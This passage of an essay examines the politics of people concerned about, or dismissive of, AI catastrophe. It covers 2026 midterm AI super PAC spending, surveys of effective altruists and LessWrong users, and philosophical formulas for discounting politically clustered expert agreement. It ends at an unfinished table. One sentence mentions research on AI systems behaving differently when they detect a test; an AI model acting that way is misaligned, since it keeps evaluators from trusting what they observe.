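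In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI announced in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. Here too a campaign group collected the names, so the list can't show what share of either party agrees.

### The 2026 midterm campaigns

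Two networks of super PACs took opposing sides on AI regulation in the November 2026 elections. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter ones, and its money comes from Anthropic, Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety. Both networks supported candidates from both parties, which is consistent with their not seeing AI as a party issue.

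Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two other races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are a poor guide to what voters think of regulation, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at the competitive races and combined the AI groups with the cryptocurrency industry's groups. By the morning after the election, the side these groups backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result.

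Those defeats don't clearly show what voters think about AI either. Democrats had a very good year and won control of Congress, and most of the candidates the AI industry backed in competitive races were Republicans. Two committees spent a total of $4.8 million supporting the best known of them, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Public First also did better with Democrats, and several of its Republicans lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Republicans lost with backing from either side of the AI debate, which suggests that the party's bad year mattered more than anything the candidates said about AI.

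We can learn slightly more from the primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, the industry group Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and the AI safety group Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. In North Carolina, Public First helped the more moderate Democrat, Valerie Foushee, hold off a challenger from her left. The spending in these two primaries did not follow a left-right divide.

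By the autumn, the general election had become more partisan. Both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats meanwhile campaigned against the industry's billionaires, whose political donations had given them plenty to criticise. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had given $116 million, and Brockman and his wife $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House of Representatives, said after the election that protecting Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority.

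Most of this campaigning was about data centres, jobs and the power of rich men, not extinction. In exit polls, about two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who identified as Republicans didn't want a new data centre in their area, but predominantly voted Republican anyway. Their party mattered more to them than their unease did. A voter who believed that AI might kill everyone would have more reason to change sides, but neither exit poll shows how many voters believed this.

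Some winning candidates did not share their sponsors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says that AI "could also destroy our kids". The main fight between the networks is now over whether Congress should override the states' AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would bar states from regulating AI, so politicians who vote to bar them will go against most of their own party's voters.

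## The politics of people who study AI risk

Those who accuse others of letting politics drive their concern about AI risk, or their dismissal of it, mostly mean people who study and write about the subject, not voters. Pollsters have asked voters about AI many times, but the evidence on the specialists comes from a few online surveys of volunteers, the newest of which is almost two years old.

### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

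In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some AI safety work, ran two surveys. About 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, answered one. About 250 effective altruists who did no technical work on alignment answered the other. Roughly 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Only four alignment researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

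AE Studio found nearly all of its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader, who had abandoned the survey partway through, suspected that it mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work, that three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year, and that they included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR.

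That answers the point about seniority fairly well. But a conservative who works on AI safety for the Pentagon and never visits either website probably wouldn't have seen the survey, so it may have missed the people whose politics differ most from the websites' readers.

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, by the research group Rethink Priorities, had 2,078 respondents. Of these, 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Rethink Priorities warns that nobody can check whether the sample is representative, because the true make-up of the movement is unknown.

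Among effective altruists and alignment researchers, people on the left outnumber conservatives by about as much as they do in social psychology. The ratio is roughly sixteen to one in the Effective Altruism Survey and seventeen to one among the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, compared with about fourteen to one in Inbar and Lammers's survey of social psychologists. These ratios leave out people who are neither on the left nor conservative, who made up only 9% of the social psychologists but about a quarter of the effective altruists and about 40% of the alignment researchers. So although almost none of the alignment researchers are conservative, they are much less politically uniform than social psychologists.

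The movement's politics have changed a little over the past decade. The libertarian share is lower than in the earliest surveys, and the centre-left share has grown steadily. Some of the recent growth came from people who had previously called themselves left. Rethink Priorities traced 228 respondents who had called themselves left in 2022, and 61 of them called themselves centre-left in 2024.

People on the right may also be leaving the movement faster. Rethink Priorities couldn't trace 85% of the respondents who were right or centre-right in 2022 (67 of 79), compared with 77% of those on the left and 72% of libertarians. Some of the untraced respondents may have taken the survey again without giving the same email address, and with so few people on the right, the difference could be chance. If it is real, the movement is becoming more politically uniform partly because dissenters drop out,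 as Duarte and colleagues feared had happened in psychology.

### Libertarians on LessWrong

LessWrong has surveyed its users on and off since 2009. The surveys ask people to choose a political label, and the options include "libertarian", which has no place on a left-right scale.

The first, *Survey Results*, had only 138 usable answers about politics, partly because some people sent in manifestos instead of choosing a label. *2011 Survey Results* had 1,090 respondents, and liberals narrowly outnumbered libertarians. The table gives the three most common labels.

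| Year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Social democrat ("socialist" in 2009 and 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 34% | 27% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% | 39% |
| 2022 | 186 | 34% | 27% | 16% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% | 22% |
| 2024 | 279 | 28% | 36% | 18% |

The libertarian share fell from 45% to about a quarter between 2009 and 2014 and has not clearly changed since. The jump in 2022 is probably misleading. *2022 Survey Results* had a small sample, so chance alone could move a figure this size by about seven points either way. The organiser also mistakenly let people type in their own labels, and later suspected that this had split responses across more labels.

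The form's wording may also explain part of the early fall. One user, a libertarian socialist, said he chose "socialist" in 2011 but would have chosen "libertarian" if the form's examples had not made clear that it meant the free-market kind.

Even so, these surveys give some support to both accounts of where the fear of AI came from and who holds it now. Torres traces the AI safety community to libertarian transhumanists, and libertarians were the largest group in 2009 on the website where much of that community formed. By 2024, liberals and social democrats together made up just over half of respondents. Conservatives were no more than 5% in 2009, 2011, 2023 or 2024.

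### Groups that nobody has surveyed properly

AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers about catastrophe, but it has not published a breakdown of their answers by politics. The best substitute is a survey from the 2000s, which found that American computer science professors were about evenly split between liberals and conservatives. If AI researchers still resembled those professors, alignment researchers would have a strong political skew compared with their colleagues. But many AI researchers are young, work for companies and did not grow up in the United States, so the survey is a poor guide to their politics.

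Campaign donation records are a poor guide to the politics of staff at the AI companies, although American federal records name the employers of people who give more than $200. The totals are useless for this purpose because the huge gifts from Greg Brockman and his wife would far outweigh anything that OpenAI's engineers gave. Counting donors instead of dollars would be better, but most people never donate, and foreign staff without permanent residence are not allowed to. The records also don't show whether a donor works on safety or in sales. Nobody seems to have published a count that avoids these problems.

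There seems to be no survey of the AI ethics community's politics either. The community very likely leans heavily left, because its main aims include reducing discrimination and exploitation, which come close to defining a progressive. It may well be more uniform than the AI safety community, but its uniformity is harder to show with numbers because AI ethics researchers have not published data on their own politics, as effective altruists have since 2014.

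No one has surveyed the politics of researchers who dismiss AI catastrophe either, though the politics of Andreessen and *n+1* are well known.

### The missing comparison group

Even perfect figures on the AI safety community's politics wouldn't show that its members worry about AI because of their politics. Effective altruists are 32 years old on average, and nearly 30% of those who named a university in the 2024 survey had attended one of the world's top 25. In America and Britain, young graduates of such universities mostly lean left whether or not they have thought about AI. The useful comparison is therefore with similar people who aren't worried about AI.

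Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 graduates fear an AI catastrophe, and that 70 of those 100 lean left. If 630 of the other 900 also lean left, then 10% of left-leaning graduates are worried, as are 10% of the rest, so political leaning is unrelated to worry. But if only 450 of the other 900 lean left, 13.5% of left-leaning graduates are worried, compared with 6.3% of the rest. Surveys of effective altruists describe only the worried group, which is the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether people who lean left are more likely to worry.

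A few results come closer to a real comparison. One, from AE Studio's two samples, counts against the idea that progressive politics produces fear of AI. The alignment researchers work on AI risk for a living, while the effective altruists on average rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes. Yet the alignment researchers were much less progressive, perhaps because they are mostly engineers and scientists, and men outnumber women among them by nearly nine to one.

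A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* did a better test, using 822 of the responses. He measured commitment to LessWrong by combining how long people had been members, how many of Yudkowsky's essays they had read, and how many points other users had given their posts. Committed members were more likely to name hostile AI as the greatest threat to humanity and more likely to be libertarian. This apparent link between libertarianism and fear of AI depended on length of membership. When he dropped that measure, committed members still feared AI more but were no longer significantly more libertarian. The long-standing members had come from Overcoming Bias, an older blog with a libertarian readership.

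In 2011, fear of AI was associated with having read the arguments and taken part in the discussions, while libertarianism was mostly associated with having joined LessWrong early. The commenter did not directly compare libertarians with everyone else, and the results don't show whether reading the essays made people more afraid or people who were already afraid read more of them. Still, they are evidence that the worry spread more through LessWrong's reading list than through its politics.

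Effective altruism may not slowly teach its members to worry about AI. AE Studio found no difference between newer and longer-standing members in how promising they thought work on AI risk was, wherever it drew the line between the two groups. If the movement gradually changed its members' views, the longer-standing ones should have rated this work higher. Members may instead absorb these views in their first months, or join because they already hold them.

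AE Studio also found a link between values and policy views. It used a statistical model to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their personalities and moral values. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and the most useful predictor of a person's response was how much they valued liberty. Presumably those who valued it most were least supportive of a pause. That would be solution aversion only if they also gave lower estimates of the danger, and AE Studio doesn't seem to have asked for estimates.

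No published survey appears to compare people's politics with the probability they give to AI catastrophe. AE Studio's anonymised data is one of two existing datasets that might help. It includes ratings by effective altruists of how promising they thought work on AI risk was. About 200 of them were progressive and about 50 were not, which would be enough to detect a difference of roughly half a point on the five-point scale. The comparison would be useful because these are similar people who disagree about AI, though thinking a cause promising is not the same as thinking a catastrophe likely. The sample includes only two conservatives, too few to draw conclusions about conservatives.

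The other dataset, *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), is much bigger, with 5,975 respondents and a public data file. It surveys readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who also ran the early LessWrong surveys. Many of these readers do not belong to the AI safety community, and those who disagree about AI would make a good comparison group if the file includes a question about AI risk. Alexander removed some of the political questions before releasing the file, because honest answers might have got people into trouble. The file may therefore lack some of the readers' least popular opinions, which would matter most for studying the right.

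### The three risks of 2015 in writing about AI

Duarte and colleagues feared that a politically uniform field would build its values into its methods, neglect unwelcome topics and describe its opponents unfairly. All three problems appear in writing about AI, on both sides.

Field's survey found that experts who knew fewer AI safety terms tended to be more dismissive of AI risk. The survey is a mild case of values built into a method. Asking about those terms is reasonable, but it treats one camp's vocabulary as the knowledge that counts. Tetlock's turnabout test involves imagining that a sceptic wrote the questionnaire instead. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, might ask safety researchers how long factories took to benefit from electric motors, and report that those who didn't know were more alarmist.

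Among people who dismiss AI risk, the phrase "stochastic parrot" does something similar. It sounds like a description of how language models work, but anyone who uses it has already accepted the disputed claim that the models understand nothing.

AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether they supported a pause and measured how much they valued liberty, but it did not ask how they would feel about a government enforcing the pause. A conservative or libertarian designing the survey would probably have asked that first. The omission is small, and AE Studio itself suggested the question for later research, but it is the sort of gap that Duarte and colleagues predicted.

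Some evidence on gender shows that the mix of people in a field can affect what it studies. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked at the interests of 719 applicants. Men were most over-represented among those who wanted to study the internal workings of AI models, and women among those interested in AI governance. AE Studio also found that female alignment researchers were slightly less inclined than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Nobody has done the same analysis by party, and four conservatives are too few to allow it.

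The dismissive writers neglect the future, a complaint Lovely made about his fellow socialists. Once a left-wing magazine has shown that today's chatbot is unreliable, it has answered a question its readers like and can easily stop there. An editor who wanted a technology company to succeed would have more reason to ask what the next model could do.

Unfair description of opponents is the easiest of the three to find. *AI Risk Skepticism*, the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, sorts sceptics' views by the kind of mistake in their thinking, so it has no category for a sceptic who is right. The questionnaire that scored optimism about natural resources as "denial" had the same fault.

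Many ideas about existential risk from AI took shape on LessWrong, where 62 of the 138 people with usable answers to a 2009 survey were libertarians and none were communists. This fits poorly with Andreessen's manifesto, which lists "existential risk" among the ideas of a campaign with roots in communism.

Critics on the left say, more plausibly, that effective altruists fear AI because they are longtermists who care more about the far future than about people alive today, but AE Studio's results suggest that this is wrong about most members. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists it surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. They rated AI risk at 3.8 out of 5 as a cause but guessed that other members would rate it at 4.4, so they overestimated how much other members cared about AI. The sample left out people doing technical work on alignment, who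 would have raised the average. The critics' description fits the movement's funders better. AE Studio found that the causes receiving the most money were closer to what members thought other members wanted than to what they wanted themselves.

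## How far political clustering should lower trust in agreement

Political clustering means that people who share a view also tend to share a political outlook. Surveys have found it among effective altruists and alignment researchers, but they don't show whether politics shaped what these people think about AI. An outsider still has to decide how much weight to give their agreement, and that of people who dismiss the danger. Two short formulas help: one adjusts a head count for errors that people have in common, and the other allows for the chance that a group would have agreed for political reasons whatever the facts were.

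### Counting people who make the same errors

Suppose 100 experts each forecast how many years it will take to build a certain machine. If their errors are unrelated, the forecasts that are too high and too low mostly cancel out, so the average is much more accurate than a single forecast. If each expert's errors have a variance (the average squared error) of 1, the error of the 100-expert average has a variance of 1/100.

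Now suppose a shared outlook pushes all 100 experts in the same direction and accounts for a tenth of each expert's variance. Averaging cuts the other nine-tenths to 0.9/100, or 0.009, but doesn't reduce the shared tenth, so the variance of the average is 0.109 of a single expert's. Averaging about nine independent experts would do as well, since 1/9 is roughly 0.11.

In general, if the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), those people count as this many independent ones:

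n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 100 people count as 100/10.9, or about 9, independent people. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. A thousand count as 9.9, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. If ρ is 0.5, 100 people count as about 2.

Changing the mix of people helps much more. If 50 of the 100 had a different outlook, and the two halves' errors were unrelated, each half would count as about 8.5 people and the whole group as about 17. This arithmetic supports political diversity, but it assumes that politics is the only thing the experts share. If all 100 had learned about AI from the same book, they could all repeat its mistakes, whatever their politics.

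The correlation has to be between people's errors, not their opinions, because good experts often agree by being right. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Barnett describes two students who each answer five in six logic problems correctly. They will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither has seen the other's work. Measuring ρ would require many past questions with known answers. Nobody has those for AI catastrophe, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

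### Copying, checking and sharing a method

Some philosophers doubt that an opinion should count for less because it depends on someone else's judgement. Barnett sets out and answers a 2013 argument for this view by Jennifer Lackey. Suppose a student, Chad, copies an exam answer from another student, Beth. If he checks her answer first, or at least satisfies himself that she is good at logic, his agreement is some further evidence that the answer is right. If he copies blindly, he is a poor judge, and we can ignore him for that reason alone. Lackey thinks we don't need a special rule about dependence in either case.

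Barnett accepts the point about checking but thinks we still need the rule. He imagines a chicken whose sex is hard to tell. One person judges by its head movements and says it is female. Millions of others judge by its strut and say it is male. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. The millions are competent and may never have met, but their verdict is worth no more than the lone dissenter's, because anyone who had heard one of them could have predicted the rest. Barnett's test asks whether we could have predicted the second opinion from the first.

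A shared political outlook can make people's judgments less independent even when nobody copies anyone else. If a thousand progressives judge every new technology by asking which rich people will profit from it, an outsider who knows one person's verdict on a technology can guess most of the others'. The same is true of a thousand libertarians who judge a claim by asking whether accepting it would give governments more power.

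Most real cases fall between blind copying and full independence. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, or 83% of the time. If Chad always copies her, his agreement leaves our confidence in her answer at 83%. If he works independently and is as good as she is, it rises to 96%. If he copies her but catches half her mistakes, and never spoils a correct answer, it rises to 91%. Lackey is therefore right that people who check what they borrow deserve some credit.

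Dissent in a group shows independence only if it is more likely when the group is wrong, so a few dissenters don't prove that members are checking the group's answers. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer to a logic question unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but his agreement is no evidence that she is right, because the roll doesn't depend on whether she is.

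Many people in the AI safety community became concerned through the same few writers, and many of those who dismiss AI as mere text prediction took the idea from one linguist. Agreement within either group is better evidence for the argument if its members would probably have rejected a bad one. An engineer who looked for a flaw and found none adds a good deal of evidence to the original author's opinion, far more than a reader who wanted the argument to be right.

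### When politics alone could explain the agreement

The formula for counting people works for numerical estimates but is less useful when a group simply agrees that a claim is true. Goldman's likelihood ratio suits that case better. Suppose the group's members judge the claim on its merits, and let *a* be the chance that they would agree on it if it were true and *b* the chance that they would agree on it if it were false. The likelihood ratio is *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.5, because experts often fail to agree even on true claims, and *b* is 0.01, because they rarely all accept a false one, the ratio is 50.

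Now let *h* be the chance that the group's shared outlook would have fixed its agreement whether or not the claim was true. There are two ways for the group to agree. With probability *h*, politics settles the matter. With probability 1 − h, it does not, and the group agrees with probability *a* or *b* as before. The likelihood ratio becomes:

(h + (1 − h)a) / (h + (1 − h)b)

The table uses a = 0.5 and b = 0.01. The last column shows the effect on someone who thought the claim was 10% likely before hearing of the agreement.

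| Chance that politics fixed the agreement (h) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Most of the fall in the ratio happens while *h* is small. A one-in-a-hundred chance that politics fixed the agreement halves the ratio, because politics is then as likely as honest error to have made the group agree on something false. The ratio can also never exceed 1/*h*, so if there is a one-in-ten chance that politics fixed a group's agreement, that agreement can multiply the odds by at most ten, however large and able the group is.

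Any estimate of *h* needs evidence, so suggesting that politics might have caused a consensus is not enough to discredit it. A large political skew does not by itself make *h* high, since chemists can lean heavily one way without affecting the boiling points they measure. The replication results in psychology are a reason to keep *h* low for ordinary experiments, even in a very liberal field, but they are a much weaker reason to keep it low for questions on which nobody can run the experiment again.

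### Agreement against a group's inclination

The calculation changes if a group agrees on something that its politics would lead it to reject. Suppose a libertarian group has a 10% chance of denying, on political grounds alone, that an industry needs regulation. If the group nevertheless agrees that the industry needs it, politics can't have fixed the agreement, so only one of the two ways of agreeing is left. The ratio is (1 − h)a divided by (1 − h)b, which simplifies to a/b, the full 50. It would be 50 even if the group had been 90% likely to follow its politics.

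This result assumes, among other things, that the group has agreed. Mowshowitz and Buterin accept strong measures against AI risk, but Andreessen and Hanson do not, so libertarians as a group have not agreed. Advocates who search through thousands of libertarians would probably find a few who want regulation whether or not AI was dangerous.

Another condition is that nothing else pushed the group towards the claim, such as an employer's interest or a wish to seem open-minded. The outsider also has to know which way the group's politics would incline it before hearing its conclusion. Otherwise, as with solution aversion, the outsider could pick an inclination to fit any opinion.

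Agreement should therefore be the strongest evidence when it comes from groups with opposing politics. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an issue is so political that everyone on the left accepts a claim and everyone on the right rejects it. Otherwise, each group judges the claim on its merits, with *a* and *b* as before. If the left and the right both accept the claim, politics cannot explain the agreement, and their two ratios of 50 multiply to give 2,500. If two left-wing groups accept it, the ratio is only about 3.2.

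That is lower than the 5.0 for a single left-wing group because two groups judging separately on the merits would both accept a true claim only a quarter of the time, whereas politics would make both accept it every time. Adding a second like-minded group therefore makes politics a better explanation of the agreement.

The figure of 2,500 is far too high for any real case, because it was calculated as if left and right reached their conclusions independently. If both took their opinion from the same scientists, the agreement between them adds no evidence beyond the scientists' own agreement. This is probably true of the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed.

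Barnett shows that agreement between opponents can in principle be stronger evidence than agreement between independent thinkers. He imagines two people who like to disagree with each other, each of whom is right five times in six. In two-thirds of cases both are right, and in the other third exactly one is wrong, so whenever they agree, they are correct. He admits that anyone is unlikely to meet such a perfect pair, but thinks that milder versions exist, such as two colleagues with complementary skills who rarely make mistakes on the same subject. Political opponents who look hard for faults in each other's claims might be another example, provided that hostility doesn't stop them from agreeing when the other side is right.

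### A discount does not support the other side

In the table, belief falls from 85% towards 10% as politics becomes a more likely explanation, but never below the 10% at which it started. Someone who learns that a group's agreement was wholly political has lost a reason to believe the claim but has not gained a reason to reject it, so their belief should return to what it was before they heard of the agreement. If researchers proved that every member of the AI safety community feared AI for political reasons, our estimate of the danger should return to what it was before we heard the community's view.

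The ratio could fall below one only if the group were more likely to agree on a claim when it was false. Sartwell (2015), in *Anti-Social Epistemology*, comes close to saying this about everyone's own group when he writes that giving extra weight to what the people around you believe is "exactly the wrong way to figure out whom to believe". This is a sound warning against treating friends' agreement as independent evidence, since friends often share both politics and sources. But the claim that one's friends are usually wrong would need some explanation of what draws them towards falsehood.

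The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), thinks such accounts are hard to find. He lists nine claims from American politics, on topics such as abortion, the minimum wage, gun control and carbon taxes. Holding a view on one doesn't logically commit a person to a view on most of the others. But in a survey of 406 people, views on all nine correlated with where people placed themselves politically, at between about 0.48 and 0.58. For comparison, the correlation between male students' height and weight is about 0.4.

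If one side is right about all nine claims, the other must be wrong about all nine, which Joshi calls being "anti-reliable". Ignorance wouldn't explain this, because people who guessed every answer on a hard two-option physics quiz would still get about half right. Intelligence and trust in experts don't explain it either, because neither side is clearly more intelligent and the two sides distrust experts on different subjects. Joshi thinks the most promising explanation is that the two sides respond to different moral considerations, but either side could use it against the other. He thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything and that both hold many of their views for reasons unconnected with the truth. He wants committed partisans to become less confident and to read more of what the other side reads.

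Joshi's argument is a reason to discount a view on AI that someone holds as one of many opinions in a party's package. It applies only weakly at the moment, because views on AI catastrophe follow party much more loosely than views on guns do. It also does not apply to libertarians and Marxists, whose opinions may all follow from one principle, so that a single mistake could explain many wrong answers. His example is an engineer who has the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity and so gets every part of a landing wrong.

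That exemption does not cover how much weight a group's agreement deserves. If a thousand libertarians all apply the same principle to AI, an error in that principle would mislead all of them, so their agreement should count as closer to one person's opinion than to a thousand independent ones.

### Whether a cluster can be a good sign

Brian Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that finding yourself in a political cluster should make you *more* confident that you are right about everything. He imagines a population in which some people think for themselves and are a little better than chance on every question, while others cluster around leaders by adopting all of a leader's opinions. The independent thinkers are like people tossing coins weighted towards heads. In a large population, the sequence of all heads will turn up more often than any other particular sequence, so the independent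 thinkers cluster around the truth.

A person who is right 60% of the time has less than a 1% chance of being right on all of ten questions. But if there are two clusters, one of followers and the other centred on the truth, someone at the core of one of them has about a 50% chance of being right on all ten. This also answers Joshi, because the people in the wrong cluster followed a leader who happened to be wrong about the disputed questions, so they need no strange attraction to falsehood.

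For a single disputed question, Hedden's conclusion is nearly the same as Joshi's, though it sounds like the opposite. He says that if there are two clusters and no other evidence about which is right, a person's confidence should rise to nearly 100% on questions where the clusters agree and fall to about 50% where they don't. He notes that evidence on a disputed question itself may then justify confidence well above 50%.

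Hedden's 50% is a poor guide to AI risk because it depends on how many clusters an outsider counts. If accelerationists and progressives who dismiss the risk are two clusters and the AI safety community is a third, Hedden's rule gives the safety community's concern a one-third chance of being right. Counting the first two as one cluster raises that chance to a half, without any new evidence about AI. The model also assumes that independent thinkers do better than chance on every question, which nobody can check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

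The model is more useful for its description of what the clusters look like. Many independent thinkers who cluster around the truth will hold nearly the same opinions but differ on details, while followers will match their leader exactly. Hedden admits that this difference disappears if followers copy only most of their leader's opinions. Still, a group whose members disagree about the timing of advanced AI, the merits of a pause and the best kind of law gives somewhat less reason for suspicion than a group whose members agree on all three.

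### Which came first, the politics or the belief

The value of *h* depends on why people who share a view of AI also share a political outlook. One possible reason, and the one critics have in mind, is that politics shaped the belief, as when someone doubts a danger because they dislike the remedy. In that case, the discount applies in full.

The belief may instead have led people to the group. Suppose that 1,000 people of varied politics study the arguments about AI, and the 100 who become worried start an organisation. Everyone in it agrees that AI is dangerous, but this agreement has a likelihood ratio of about one, because people who were not persuaded never joined. This is true even though politics has not distorted anyone's judgement. An outsider should consider the share of people who were persuaded, which is 100 out of 1,000. The same applies to any group that people join because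 of their opinions, including a network of accelerationists.

Beliefs can also change people's politics. An engineer who becomes frightened of AI may start to favour regulation, vote for candidates who promise it, and end up calling herself a progressive. A survey taken afterwards would show that progressives worry more about AI, even though her politics did not cause her worry. In that case, the link between politics and worry is no reason to trust her opinion less.

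Finally, something else, such as the universities that many effective altruists attended, may have caused both their politics and their worry about AI. Whether an outsider should discount their agreement then depends on the common cause. If they worry because of what they learned about AI at university, their training is a good reason to listen to them. If they picked up both their worries and their politics because these were fashionable among their friends, the outsider should discount their agreement because fashion produced it, whatever their politics.

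In the 2011 LessWrong survey, length of membership probably explained the apparent link between libertarianism and fear of AI. Timing can also help rule out some explanations. If people's politics were stable for years before they heard the arguments about AI, their views on AI can't have produced their politics.

Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a mere cause of a belief from a cause that is also grounds for it. He believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Similarly, "you just believe that because you joined an AI safety group" may describe a mere cause, such as wanting to please new friends, or it may describe how the person came across good evidence. The origin of a belief counts against it only if that origin would probably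 have produced the same belief had it been false, which is the condition that defines *h*.

### Judging opponents from inside a camp

The formulas suit an outsider with no opinion. Someone who already belongs to a camp must also decide how far to trust the people in the other one. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view. On this view, if you think a friend is as likely as you to be right about a question, and you then disagree, you should still think the two of you equally likely to be right. You must judge your friend's reliability without relying on your reasoning about the disputed question, because otherwise you could dismiss anyone for disagreeing with you.

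Giving equal weight to other clever people's opinions seems to require people to give up nearly all their political opinions, since everyone knows clever people who disagree with them. Elga replies with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of politics. They disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is, and she needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight.

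One could object that Ann is assuming she was right about the related questions too. She could instead treat the whole cluster as a single disagreement and ask who is more reliable on all of it. Elga answers that once Ann has set aside so much of what she thinks, there is no fact about how reliable she would consider Beth.

If that is right, Ann may keep her opinion, but Beth can dismiss Ann by the same reasoning. An outsider who sees each camp discount the other for disagreeing learns only that the camps disagree. Elga accepts that in practice people will defer most to those whose views on related matters resemble their own. Clusters can form and last this way even if everyone in them reasons well.

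*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) makes a similar point about party supporters. It argues that they may believe their own side more readily because they are aiming at the truth and have inferred that people on their side are more likely to be right. The usual explanation is that they value loyalty over accuracy. It would therefore be unfair to assume that members of a politically uniform group are dishonest or irrational. Their agreement should still be discounted just as much, because even if thousands of people sensibly trust the same few sources, their opinions depend on those sources.

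Elga's reasoning also gives the AI camps less support for dismissing each other over politics than it may seem to, because other related subjects matter more. Ann's belief that Beth is wrong about abortion gives her little evidence about whether Beth can judge how fast AI will improve. Beth's past forecasts about AI, or her understanding of how companies test their models, would be better guides. A conservative who dismisses someone's fear of AI because that person is wrong about taxes goes beyond anything Elga defends, as does a progressive who dismisses an accelerationist for the same reason.

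### Weighing the arguments and ignoring who holds them

Some people would skip these calculations and study the arguments without regard to who makes them, since whether a machine could deceive its makers doesn't depend on how anyone votes. Joshi discusses a strict form of this view, on which a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their belief whatever they learn about its origin or about who disagrees. Hedden, following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, accepts a milder form, on which the direct evidence on a question should still count after we have considered who believes what.

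The strict view goes too far. Joshi adapts an example in which a group of people read statistics about whether pets can help patients. The experimenters then reveal that they influenced some of the readers beforehand, and that most of those readers decided that pet therapy works, while most of the others decided that it doesn't. A reader who came to believe in pet therapy, and doesn't know whether they were influenced, can't reasonably reply that they found the statistics convincing, because the influence may be the reason they did. A political outlook could affect a reader's judgement of an essay on AI in the same way.

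Even if readers ignore who holds a view and judge every published argument perfectly, they could still end up with a lopsided picture, because a politically uniform field fails to produce some arguments.

But the milder view is right that trusting agreement less is no reason to trust the arguments less. A valid proof remains valid even if its author was biased. People who can follow the reasoning about AI should judge it on its merits, without counting it twice. Someone already convinced by an argument learns little from hearing that a thousand others were convinced by it too, unless those people were well placed to find a flaw that he or she would have missed.

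How much an outsider should rely on experts' agreement depends on how well they can judge the research themselves. A software engineer can read the research on whether AI systems behave differently when they detect a test, and so needs the experts' agreement less than a retired teacher who probably can't assess it. The discount for political clustering therefore matters more to the teacher.

### A concerned group and a dismissive group

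The same formula applies to both sides of the AI debate. For example, an outsider might start by giving a 20% chance to the claim that AI catastrophe is likely enough to demand action now. One group of experts agrees that the claim is true, and another agrees that it is false. The groups are the staff of two university departments who took their jobs before they had thought about AI, so nobody joined either group because of their opinion on the claim.

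Suppose each group has a 0.5 chance of agreeing on the right answer and a 0.1 chance of agreeing on the wrong one. The second figure is ten times that in the earlier example, because experts who can't test their forecasts are more likely to be wrong together. That change alone cuts the likelihood ratio from 50 to 5, so either group's agreement is fairly weak evidence even without any politics. The values in the table are illustrative, and the table assumes that the two groups formed their opinions separately.

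| Chance that politics fixed the concerned group's agreement | Chance that politics fixed the dismissive group's agreement | Outsider's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
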